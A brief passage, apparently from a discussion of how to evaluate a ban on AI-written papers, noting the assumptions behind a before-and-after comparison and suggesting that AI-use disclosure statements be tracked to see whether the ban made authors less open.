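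This assumes that the two rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount, and that careless authors didn't post their papers elsewhere. A tester should also track how often papers include AI-use statements over the same period. If the statements became rarer while the use of AI in writing stayed the same, the ban would have made authors less open about it.
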